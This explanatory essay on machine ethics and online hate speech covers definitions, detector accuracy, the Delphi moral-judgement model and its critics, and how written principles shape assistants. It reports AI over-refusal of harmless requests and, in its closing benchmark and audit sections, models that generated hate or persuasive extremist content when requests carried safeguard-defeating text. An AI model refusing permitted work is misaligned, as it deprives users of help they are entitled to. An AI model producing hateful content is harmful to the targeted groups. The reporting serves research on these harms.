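# Machine ethics for language systems: designing chatbots that avoid harm and protecting users from online hate speech

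## What hate speech is, and how software judges language

Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people because of a group characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Companies that make chatbots (programs that converse in ordinary language) try to keep them from producing it, and social media platforms use other programs to find it in users' posts. Removing, hiding, labeling or choosing to leave those posts is called content moderation.

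Hateful posts make up a small share of what people write online. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a record of every public tweet posted on Twitter (now X) on one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. That still came to roughly 225,000 new hateful tweets that day, and someone who scrolled past 200 tweets a day would have seen a hateful one about every two days.

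### Three definitions and one post

Hate speech has no single agreed definition. The United Nations uses a working definition but stresses that international law has no agreed one, as *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) points out. Scholars, lawmakers and platforms have each written their own definitions for their own purposes.

Scholars often use Paula Fortuna and Sérgio Nunes's definition of hate speech, and *Quarantining online hate speech* (Ullmann and Tomalin, 2019) adopts it. It covers language that "attacks or diminishes, that incites violence or hate against groups" on grounds such as religion, descent, national or ethnic origin, sexual orientation or gender identity. The list of grounds is open-ended, and the definition explicitly includes subtle forms and humour.

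European criminal law is much narrower. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group, or a member of it, on grounds of race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The decision does not list sex or sexual orientation. States may choose to punish only conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order, and national laws differ a good deal.

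On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, hate speech falls under Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which prohibits direct attacks on people, rather than concepts or institutions, on the basis of "protected characteristics" that include race, religion, disability, caste, sex and gender identity. The policy then lists several pages of specifics, including slurs, comparisons with vermin, insults to intelligence and calls to shut a group out of jobs or public places, along with a series of exceptions.

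The invented post "Women should not be allowed to teach in secondary schools" is mild hate speech under the scholarly definition because it diminishes women as a group. The European decision does not cover it because sex is not on its list of protected characteristics. Meta allows it because its ban on calls for economic exclusion exempts arguments for limiting teaching, police and military jobs by gender.

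Small edits to the post can change which rules it breaks. "Women are too stupid to teach in secondary schools" breaks Meta's rule on insults to intelligence but still falls outside the European decision. "Belgians should not be allowed to teach in our schools" breaks Meta's rule on exclusion, because the exception covers gender but not nationality. The European decision does protect this group, but a prosecutor would still have to show that this one sentence incited hatred.

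These three definitions have different aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* entry quotes the legal scholar Robert Post, who says one can define hate speech by the harm it causes, the kind of words it uses, the ideas it conveys or its affront to dignity, and that the choice must depend on what the definer wants to achieve. Lawmakers have reason to define it narrowly when offenders can be sent to prison, while researchers who want to study everything from jokes to threats have reason to define it broadly. The entry also cites the philosopher Alexander Brown, who concludes that the term covers a family of meanings with no common core.

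Definitions of hate speech overlap more than Brown's view suggests. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, broke 20 definitions from research, platforms and official bodies into 14 elements and found four that almost all share: a form of communication, a target, hostile content, and a group characteristic that the hostility addresses. The definitions differ on the rest, such as whether hate can be implicit (conveyed without slurs or open insults) and which exceptions to allow.

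### Toxicity is the wider category

Toxicity is a broader label for rude or disrespectful language, whether or not it targets a group. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) notes that it includes hate speech, among many other things. Individual products, such as Google's Perspective, have their own wording for it.

*Profanity as a cue*, by Ye, Song and colleagues, treats hatefulness and swearing as separate questions, which gives four kinds of sentence. A complaint that the "fucking train" is late again is profane but harmless. The slogan "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve" contains no profanity but is hateful on the paper's labelling. A program that flags the complaint about the train may suit somebody who wants a politer comment section, but flagging it as hate speech is an error, and one that software often makes.

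### Machine ethics and its two tasks

Machine ethics tries to build moral considerations into a machine's own behavior. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) describe its aim as ensuring that machines behave acceptably toward the people who use them. Computer ethics, by contrast, is about how people ought to behave with computers, a distinction that *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) also makes. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how much ethics they contain. Some merely have ethical effects, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety built into their design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out. Explicit ethical agents would weigh ethical information and settle conflicts between principles, and full ethical agents would also have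 consciousness and free will. A filter that blocks a list of slurs is an implicit ethical agent. A program that takes a written rule and works out whether a quoted slur breaks it does part of what Moor hoped explicit agents would do, although it may not act from ethics in the sense he intended.

Machine ethics for language involves both governing what a system says and judging what people say. These two tasks use overlapping techniques, but mistakes in them have different consequences. When a chatbot refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one (over-refusal), the user loses an answer but can usually rephrase. When a platform's program wrongly flags a post, the person who wrote it may lose the chance to speak, often without learning why.

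Makers control what a chatbot says at four points. The first is pretraining, in which a large language model (a program with billions of adjustable numbers) learns to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous body of writing, some of it hateful. The second is fine-tuning, in which the company trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. Third, the company or its customer adds a system prompt, which gives the chatbot standing instructions before any user writes to it. Fourth, they may add an output filter, a second program that checks each reply before the user sees it. Like a platform's detector, this filter decides whether a text belongs to a forbidden category.

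### From word lists to language models

The oldest way to make that decision is a word list. The program flags any text that contains a forbidden term, which is cheap to run, fast and easy to explain, but it can perform badly even under favourable conditions. Tonneau and colleagues searched all 375 million tweets and retweets from a single day for nine phrases in four languages, each an outright call to kill the members of a group. The search produced 90 hits, of which the team judged 5 to be real violent hate. The list also missed most of the violent hateful tweets posted that day, which the team estimated at about 11,000, though they had built it as a probe and never meant it to be complete. Philosophers have raised the same two objections to defining hate speech by its vocabulary, since a hateful statement such as "Arabs out of France" may contain no slur, and people use slurs about themselves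 in pride or familiarity.

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, usually by giving it a score between 0 and 1. Its makers first collect thousands of posts and write instructions for labelling them. Several people then label each post, and the majority label becomes the official answer. During training, the program scores a post, compares the score with the official answer and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the gap. It repeats this until its scores closely match the labels. Finally, the makers test it on new posts. The program learns whatever patterns separate the posts that these labellers called hateful from the rest, without being given a definition of hate speech.

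The software's judgments therefore depend on its labellers, who often disagree. The 36 people who labelled tweets for Tonneau and colleagues were native or near-native speakers working from a detailed codebook, with hidden test items to catch carelessness. Their agreement on whether a tweet was hateful, merely offensive or neutral was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. In one group of 423 tweets whose final label was "hateful", all three labellers had independently chosen that label for only 103. These figures are typical of the field. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports 0.56 for its own toxicity labels, on a similar scale, and between 0.46 and 0.64 for three earlier collections.

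Some of the disagreement between labellers comes from carelessness. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites work in which people answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. But some of it depends on who the labellers are, what they believe and how experienced they are. In two online studies, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that more conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes an earlier finding that amateurs call more text hate speech than experts do, even after both receive training.

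Asking the people a post is about helps, but it raises toxicity ratings for posts about some groups and lowers them for others. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings from members of a target group with those from outsiders. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, and posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A classifier trained on outsiders' majority votes would therefore miss abuse of Asian people and suppress harmless posts about the other groups.

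With a large language model, a moderator can write the rule in ordinary language, paste in a post and ask for a verdict, without supplying labelled examples. Anyone can then change how the model judges posts by rewording the rule. Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, tested two small open models on 3,728 sentences under seven definitions of hate speech. With a definition modelled on Reddit's policy, Qwen 2.5 missed 3% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 28% of the non-hateful ones. With one modelled on Croatia's criminal code, it missed 18% and wrongly flagged 21%. However, Dragomir scored every run against the same labels, so some of the extra misses may be cases where the model correctly applied a narrower law.

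Individual words still sway the new method's judgments. Ye and colleagues tested four small open language models and Perspective on sentences in which they had masked or added a swear word. Masking the word in harmless sentences sharply raised the share that the systems judged correctly, and adding one to harmless sentences that had none lowered it. Masking also made the systems miss more hateful sentences, although the researchers concede that the masked word sometimes carried part of the hate. Sentences that quote hate in order to reject it are harder still. In Dragomir's tests, the other model, Llama 3, correctly cleared 3% of them with a basic definition and 34% with the most helpful one. These are small models, far behind the leading systems of late 2026, and a specialised moderation model, Llama Guard 3, was less affected by the swear words.

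### Thresholds, precision and recall

A score does nothing until somebody decides where to act on it. The threshold is the score above which the system treats a text as hateful. Two kinds of mistake follow from any choice. A false positive is an acceptable post that the system flags, and a false negative is a hateful post that it misses. Three proportions describe the outcome:

- Recall is the share of hateful posts that the system flags.
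- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful.
- Prevalence is the share of all posts that are hateful, whatever the system does.

In a made-up example, users write 1,000,000 posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are hateful. A detector with 80% recall catches 8,000 of the hateful posts. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 acceptable posts, or 49,500. Only about 14% of the 57,500 flagged posts are hateful. Acceptable posts outnumber hateful ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate produces far more mistaken flags than correct ones.

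Precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)), where the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the system flags.

Raising the threshold makes the detector more cautious. The figures below are again invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Hateful posts caught | Hateful posts missed | Acceptable posts flagged | Precision |
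|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 5% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| Higher | 50% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50% |
| Highest | 20% | 0.05% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 495 | 80% |

At the top setting, the system flags few innocent users but misses four in five hateful posts. The best row to choose depends on what happens to a flagged post, since a mistaken warning harms the author far less than a mistaken deletion.

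Prevalence also explains why detectors look better in tests than on a platform. HateCheck, the widely used set of test sentences on which Dragomir's was based, is about 68% hateful. On that set, the detector in the example, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, would have a precision of 97%. At the 0.29% prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues measured on Twitter, its precision would be about 4%.

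Their results on real tweets support this. They tested the most popular open classifiers for each language alongside Perspective, and no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since succeeded by stronger ones, reached high recall only with very low precision. Much of the difficulty was in separating hate speech from toxicity. Offensive tweets that targeted no group made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets.

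The scores were still useful. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that 4 or 5% of the tweets in that top group were hateful, which is far too low to justify automatic deletion but about sixteen times the rate on the platform as a whole. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that such scores are best used to decide what human reviewers should look at first.

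### A score is not a measure of harm

A classifier's score reflects the model's confidence that a post belongs to a category, based on its likeness to posts that labellers put there. The score does not measure how bad the post is, so a post that scores 0.95 is not necessarily worse than one that scores 0.60. Even as a measure of confidence, the score may not match the true odds. A classifier may well score "Belgians are idiots", a plain insult to a nationality, near 1. A coded hint that a certain family should leave town before something happens to their house is much more dangerous, but it may score in the middle because it contains none of the usual words.

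Severity is a separate judgement, and people make it even among posts that break the same rule. In slides on its policy discussions, Facebook (2019) reported that its own research had found people perceived "boys are gross" as less severe than the same remark about the transgender community, although both violated its standards as attacks on the basis of gender. Meta's current policy has two tiers, with dehumanising comparisons and slurs in the more severe one and most insults in the other. To find out whether Twitter was more likely to remove violent hate than other hate, Tonneau and colleagues had two labellers go through the hateful tweets again and mark whether each was violent, rather than inferring severity from a score.

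## Delphi: a model trained to give moral judgements

Delphi is a language model that takes a short description of an action and returns a moral judgement, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. Like a hate speech classifier, Delphi learned from people's labels, but its labels covered right and wrong in general.

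Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, gave two reasons for teaching by example instead of programming in moral principles. AI systems of the time could not apply abstract rules to complicated situations, and people disagree about the principles, so scientists alone should not choose them. The team borrowed its approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed finding shared moral values by looking for patterns in many people's judgements on many cases, but never carried this out.

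### The Commonsense Norm Bank

The team trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples that they had assembled from five existing datasets of crowdworkers' judgements.

| Source | Entries | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | Rules of thumb about everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
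| Scruples | 28,296 | Pairs of actions, with a choice of the worse one |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Social media posts with labels for offensiveness and bias |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | Clear-cut everyday cases |

Social Chemistry supplies about 87% of the entries. Crowdworkers were given situations from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums, including "Am I the Asshole?", and wrote rules about them, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. The Social Bias Inference Corpus is small but is the most relevant to hate speech. Delphi's team rewrote its posts as actions, so Delphi learned to condemn "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women".

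The 1.7 million entries include many rewordings of the same judgement. A rule from Social Chemistry could appear in the bank in six forms: as an action and as a question, each with and without the surrounding situation, as a statement to agree with, and as a reversed statement to reject. Based on the entry counts, the bank holds roughly 300,000 separate judgements.

Delphi is based on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. An earlier project had trained T5-11B on commonsense questions to produce a model called Unicorn, and Jiang and colleagues made Delphi by training Unicorn on the Norm Bank for about three days. A version without the commonsense training scored almost the same.

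Delphi accepts two main kinds of query. In free-form mode, the user describes an action, and the model classifies it as good, bad or discretionary (a matter of personal choice) and adds a short comment. In yes/no mode, the user enters a moral claim, such as "women cannot be scientists", and the model agrees or disagrees. A third mode compared two actions, but the team later withdrew it from the public demo.

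### What the accuracy figure measures

Jiang and colleagues scored Delphi in several ways on examples it had not seen in training, and compared it with GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Their main result was that Delphi reached 92.8% accuracy.

| Test | Delphi | GPT-3, shown 30 examples | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form: good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
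| Free-form: bad or not bad | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Yes/no: agree or disagree | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Free-form comment, rated by people | 91.2% | 83.9% | – |
| Yes/no comment, rated by people | 94.3% | 81.6% | – |

The 92.8% is the average of the last two rows, for which three crowdworkers voted on whether each of Delphi's comments was plausible. This is an easier test than checking whether Delphi's answer matches a judgement people gave before seeing it. The three-way choice does compare Delphi's answers with the original labels, and there Delphi was wrong about one time in five.

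The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), added two later OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 79.4% and 79.5% without any examples. The researchers take this as evidence that general training does not give a model the full ability to predict human moral judgement. But the test questions came from the same bank as Delphi's training data, so familiarity with how those crowdworkers labelled things also raises a model's score. GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% once it had seen 30 examples, which suggests that familiarity accounts for a good part of the gap with Delphi. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026.

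For a fairer test of understanding, the researchers wrote 259 situations with added details that ought to change the verdict. Delphi got 88.7% right and GPT-3 at best 75.4%. For instance, Delphi rated mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as okay "if you live in the middle of nowhere".

### Verdicts that change with the wording

Other details changed the verdict when they should not have. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi rated practising the drums as acceptable at 12:00pm and 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm. It rated "performing genocide" as wrong but returned "okay" when "if it creates jobs" was added. They suggest that harmless phrases which usually accompany good actions can change the verdict on a terrible one. An essay from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, noted that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable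 but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors to the site also got racist and sexist verdicts, and within days it carried a disclaimer.

To look for prejudice more systematically, the team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, producing about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. The errors were concentrated in statements about poor and homeless people and people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East, and there were none in statements about gender and sexual orientation. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the disagreement to 0.2%, so some of the errors may have occurred because Delphi interpreted the statements as descriptions of how the world is. The team then had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the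 demo, many of them about race, gender or religion, and added the corrections to the training data. The resulting model, Delphi+, disagreed with 0.7% of the original statements.

### Hate speech detection and story writing

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether moral training helps a model recognise hate speech when labelled examples are scarce. They gave Delphi, Unicorn and T5-11B 100 labelled posts each from the first round of Dynahate, a dataset built over four increasingly difficult rounds. The three models did about equally well on new posts from the first round. On the harder rounds, Delphi's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 67.6 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for Unicorn and 56.1 for T5-11B.

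They repeated the test on Latent Hatred, a set of tweets from hate groups and their followers that includes many implicit attacks. After training on 100 of these tweets, Delphi was 71.0% accurate and T5-11B 67.1%. When the models had trained only on Dynahate, Delphi's lead over Unicorn on Latent Hatred was 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

These results show that Delphi was a better starting point than the models it came from. The team did not compare it with purpose-built hate speech detectors, and at 71% accuracy it still misclassified nearly three in ten tweets. It is also unclear whether the gain came from learning moral norms, as the authors argue. Delphi had already been trained on thousands of posts with offensiveness labels from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and these alone might explain the gain.

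The second experiment used Delphi to steer another program's writing. A smaller language model received the first sentence of a story and proposed five next sentences. Delphi scored the story so far with each one added, and the system kept a top-scoring version and repeated the process until the story had five sentences. Human raters then scored 100 stories. Stories chosen by Delphi averaged 51.3 for care, meaning kindness and concern for others' pain, compared with 39.3 for stories chosen by a program that detects positive emotion. The quality of the writing was about the same. The method can only choose among the sentences the model proposes, and the opening lines were about innocuous subjects such as handball and darts. The experiment did not test whether the method would restrain a model that someone is provoking into hatred.

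### The objection to averaged opinion

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues argued against all models that generate moral verdicts, using Delphi as their main example. They had posted a first version, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), within weeks of Delphi's release.

Their central argument starts from what Delphi learns in training, which is to estimate p(j | s), the probability that a labeller would give judgement j to situation s. If it did this perfectly, it would reproduce a poll of the labellers at the time they labelled the data. In a hypothetical case, 55 of 100 labellers think it wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings, and 45 think it fine. A survey would report the split, but Delphi would return "it's wrong", which omits the minority view and turns a fact about opinion into a ruling on what people may do.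 That ruling assumes that the majority is right, which nothing in the data supports.

Averaging people's answers can work when a question has a single answer that can be checked. Talat and colleagues give the example of a contest in which the mean guess of an ox's weight came very close to the truth. They argue that morality has no such single answer. They point out that prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and that many people once accepted slavery. Views on slavery changed because some people argued against the prevailing view. A model that turns the prevailing view into a norm offers no way to argue back, which they call "populism without democracy".

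Talat and colleagues also object that a sentence or two rarely holds enough context for a moral judgement, and that much of the Norm Bank is not about morality. For example, Delphi rated drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as "bad", which is medical advice. They are more worried about accountability. A crowdworker who makes a judgement can answer for it, but Delphi recombines thousands of such judgements into new ones that no individual made or can defend. Where the sources record who the labellers were, most were white Americans, and Delphi presents their opinions as common sense. Talat and colleagues conclude that such systems would be unsafe no matter how accurate they became. They would rather have developers build in particular safeguards, as car makers fit seat belts, than build systems that reason about ethics. In Moor's terms, they prefer implicit ethical agents to explicit ones.

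### How far the reply succeeds

Jiang and colleagues responded in a revision of their paper, and on one point their argument is the stronger one. Talat and colleagues had said that a model built from conflicting judgements would contradict itself and so could not yield a system of ethics. Jiang and colleagues replied that moral philosophers routinely begin with conflicting intuitions. In the method Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and their judgements on particular cases until the two fit together. Conflicting judgements can therefore lead to consistent conclusions, though Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi does not itself make these adjustments.

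Their answer on description and prescription is weaker. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. But the survey's results are for a stated population and are broken down by country, whereas Delphi returned "it's wrong" without giving a population or a percentage. The comparison would hold for a model that returned "most of our American labellers disapproved".

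The authors also suggest that, if moral truths exist, averaging many judgements might approach them, just as averaging guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. This directly contradicts the argument about the ox, and it is flawed even if moral truths do exist, because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but not a prejudice that most labellers share. The authors concede that a crowd-trained model is open to "systemic, shared prejudices" and needs principles of justice to correct it.

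Delphi's developers mostly agree with their critics about authority and accountability. They say nobody should use Delphi as a source of moral advice, and they support regulation to prevent misuse. Yejin Choi, the project's leader, told GeekWire that fears of a machine built to replace human moral judgement were "an irrational response". Yet the developers recommend using Delphi as a component inside other AI systems, where responsibility is hardest to trace. If a post were removed because of a Delphi-based detector, the user would have no labeller to question or stated rule to dispute.

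### Models of moral judgement since Delphi

Several later projects took up these objections. Jiang and Talat (2023) presented some of them in a joint talk about their dispute, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality*. ClarifyDelphi addresses missing context by generating questions about the situation. Taylor Sorensen led the development of Kaleido, a model that addresses the averaging of people's judgements. If one person approves of lying to protect a friend's feelings and another disapproves, the average is neutral, just as it is for wearing a blue shirt, which nobody has a view on. Kaleido instead lists the values, rights and duties that bear on an action and estimates whether each supports or opposes it. For the lie, it would list honesty against and well-being in favour. This keeps the disagreement visible and leaves the decision to the reader. However, Kaleido's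 training data came from GPT-4, so it can inherit that model's biases.

The 2025 journal version of the Delphi paper added top-down rules, similar in spirit to the written principles that some developers now give their assistants. The new system, Delphi-Hybrid, breaks a query into parts and paraphrases, collects Delphi's verdict on each, and applies ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A solver then looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. For "mass genocide for greater good", the result is negative, and a user can see which judgements produced it. Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged trick queries from the demo and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. They also defend the bank's mixture of morals and manners, citing psychologists who see no coherent line between the two. That defence does not cover medical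 advice about soy milk, which is neither.

Researchers now also put moral questions directly to general-purpose language models. In one 2026 comparison, six leading models generally did better than non-expert people on standard ethical vignettes, but worse on new scenarios that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details. Delphi's tests hardly measured the ability to pick out relevant facts, since whoever wrote the query had already chosen which facts to include.

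## Written principles: how assistants are trained to handle hateful requests

Delphi's developers gave their model a vast number of verdicts but no rules, whereas the companies behind today's general-purpose assistants write rules down and build much of the training around them. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and trains its Claude models on it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Both documents are public, so a user who gets a strange answer can at least look up what the developer intended.

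### How a principle becomes training data

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out the original method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started with a model that earlier training had made helpful but that would still carry out many harmful requests. The first half of the method has the model rewrite its own answers:

1. The model receives a request meant to draw out something harmful, and drafts an answer.
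2. The researchers pick one of 16 written principles at random and ask the model to criticise its draft in the light of it.
3. They ask the model to revise the draft to deal with the criticism, then repeat the second and third steps, up to four revisions in all.
4. They train a model on the requests paired with the revised answers, leaving out the criticisms.

Suppose somebody asks for a leaflet saying that Belgian teachers are stupid and that local schools should not hire them. The model first drafts the leaflet. Following a written principle, it then checks the draft for anything racist, sexist or toxic, and criticises it for insulting people for their nationality. In the revision, the model declines to write the insults and offers to help with a letter about whatever has gone wrong at the school. Bai and colleagues used this method on about 183,000 requests. People had written about 42,500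 of them, and a language model had written the rest.

The second half is preference training. The newly trained model writes two answers to the same request, and another model reads them alongside a principle and picks the better one. The researchers combine these choices with people's choices about which answers are more helpful, and use them to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score. The scores relate to the choices through a standard formula:

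Probability that answer A beats answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while an answer that scores two points higher than another has about an 88% chance of being chosen over it. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant answers many requests, the preference model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For the leaflet request, a polite refusal with an offer of help should score higher than both the leaflet itself and a curt "I can't answer that".

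Crowdworkers rated the new model less harmful than one trained on people's judgements of harm. It was also less evasive, since it tended to explain its objection instead of changing the subject. But some versions lectured users or gave stock reassurances, so the team had to reword principles to discourage this.

Delphi's verdicts came from crowdworkers. In this method, a handful of employees chose the principles, in what Bai and colleagues admit was a fairly ad hoc way, and a model applied them. That makes the rules easier to inspect, but the critic can correct only what it detects, so any coded insult it misses in a draft stays in the training data.

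In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that mostly explains its reasons. The company says Claude models use this text to produce training data, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

In the first draft of the Model Spec, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the company said it intended researchers and data labellers to use the document as guidelines when creating training data, and that it was working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues published one such method at the end of that year, in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). The researchers give a model the relevant safety policy while it reasons and answers, and use another model to filter out the poor examples. They then train on the remaining examples with the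 policy removed, so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason from it without being given it.

### The two documents on hateful content

In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) assigned each instruction a level of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones. Neither users nor developers (the businesses that build products on the model) could override the rules at the top level. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the top-level rules of the February 2025 version, which include "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups". *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow such documents, notes that OpenAI also gives examples of compliant and non-compliant answers.

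Anthropic has a few absolute bans too, such as on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, but hateful content is not among them. For nearly everything else, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a list of values and possible harms.

| Request | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a group | Claude weighs the request; fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups count against it | A top-level rule forbids hateful content directed at protected groups |
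| Quote hatred in order to study it | Education and access to information count in favour, and assuming bad intent without reason is an error | The model may transform many kinds of sensitive text that a user supplies, for instance by translating it |
| Write a bigoted character | Claude may voice views that are not its own, because its honesty rules cover only sincere statements | Some dark material is acceptable in the right context, but the rule on hateful content still applies |
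| Discuss a contested political claim | By default, Claude gives balanced information in neutral terms and volunteers no opinion | The model takes an objective point of view and describes the main positions fairly |

The Spec lists the transformation rule and the rule on hateful content separately, so whether a researcher can get a racist pamphlet translated depends on how the model applies the two together.

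Suppose a user asks a chatbot to "write a campaign speech for the mayor in my novel, who wants to drive Belgian teachers out of town." Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and to choose the best response for all of them. Most people who send this one are writing fiction, and a bigot could write such a speech without help. Refusing would therefore frustrate many novelists while doing little to protect Belgians, so Claude should probably write the speech. Under the Model Spec, a model follows the user's instruction unless a higher rule conflicts with it. Whether one does here depends on whether a fictional mayor's speech is "directed at" Belgians. On a natural reading, the speech depicts hatred for a story, so the model should probably write it too.

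Now the user adds that there is no novel and that 500 copies of the speech will go to parents at the school gate on Monday. Under the Model Spec, the top-level rule applies, and a business could not lift it in its system prompt. Under the constitution, the answer changes because anyone who sends this version of the request plans to use the speech against real people.

The documents are more likely to differ over unclear requests, such as one for the mayor's speech alone, made as persuasive as possible, without a surrounding scene. A fixed rule gives users and auditors something definite to check, and a model that follows it is less likely to be swayed by a clever argument. Anthropic argues for judgement on the grounds that rules fail in unforeseen situations, and that training a model to follow a rule where it helps nobody may teach it a broader bad habit, such as protecting itself before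 the user. The drawback is that a user whose request is refused on judgement has no specific rule to dispute, which is part of what Talat and colleagues objected to in Delphi. A published constitution does at least mean that a named company has taken responsibility for the values in it.

### Which models still write hate

HateBench, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, is a test of hate speech detectors. To build it, the researchers asked language models for text about 34 groups, and so also recorded which models would write hatred. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the exercise with nine models. For each group they used three hostile requests and three friendly or neutral ones. They sent each request three times in plain form, and six more times with added text meant to defeat safeguards, which made 1,836 requests per model. These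 are six of the nine:

| Model | Hateful | Not hateful | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 699 | 1,137 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 315 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 | 316 | 1,520 |
| GPT-3.5 | 455 | 338 | 1,043 |
| Vicuna | 874 | 761 | 201 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,253 | 577 | 6 |

The first four models are OpenAI's. Half of the requests were hostile, and each model received only 306 friendly or neutral requests in plain form. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20b gave 315 and 316 non-hateful answers, so they may have answered almost all the plain harmless requests and declined almost everything else, although totals alone cannot prove it. Mistral's model received 918 hostile requests but produced more than 918 hateful texts, so either some harmless requests led to hateful texts or some texts were labelled wrongly.

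The labelling was imperfect. Becker and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, as the judge and checked it against people on 900 texts. People disagreed with about one in five of its "hateful" labels, but it missed only about 8% of the texts that people called hateful, so the counts of zero are more trustworthy than the high counts. Changes over time are harder to interpret, because the hateful count for OPT, an old Meta model, rose from 310 in the original study to 742 in the repeat even though the model was the same.

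GPT-4's count fell from 312 to zero between the two studies. Becker and colleagues conclude that developers have added safeguards to newer models. The OpenAI results support this conclusion, but Mistral's result does not. All nine models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. A company's written principles also have no effect on models that other companies trained.

Tests of larger commercial systems also found wide differences between developers. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to persuade someone of harmful beliefs, including extremist ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Between May and June 2026, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested four consumer chatbots in long conversations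 about the kinds of harm covered by Canada's online safety law. In about a third of their attempts, the chatbot produced harmful content or helped to produce it. When they put one request to all four, Gemini supplied the content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation at the start, and ChatGPT fell in between.

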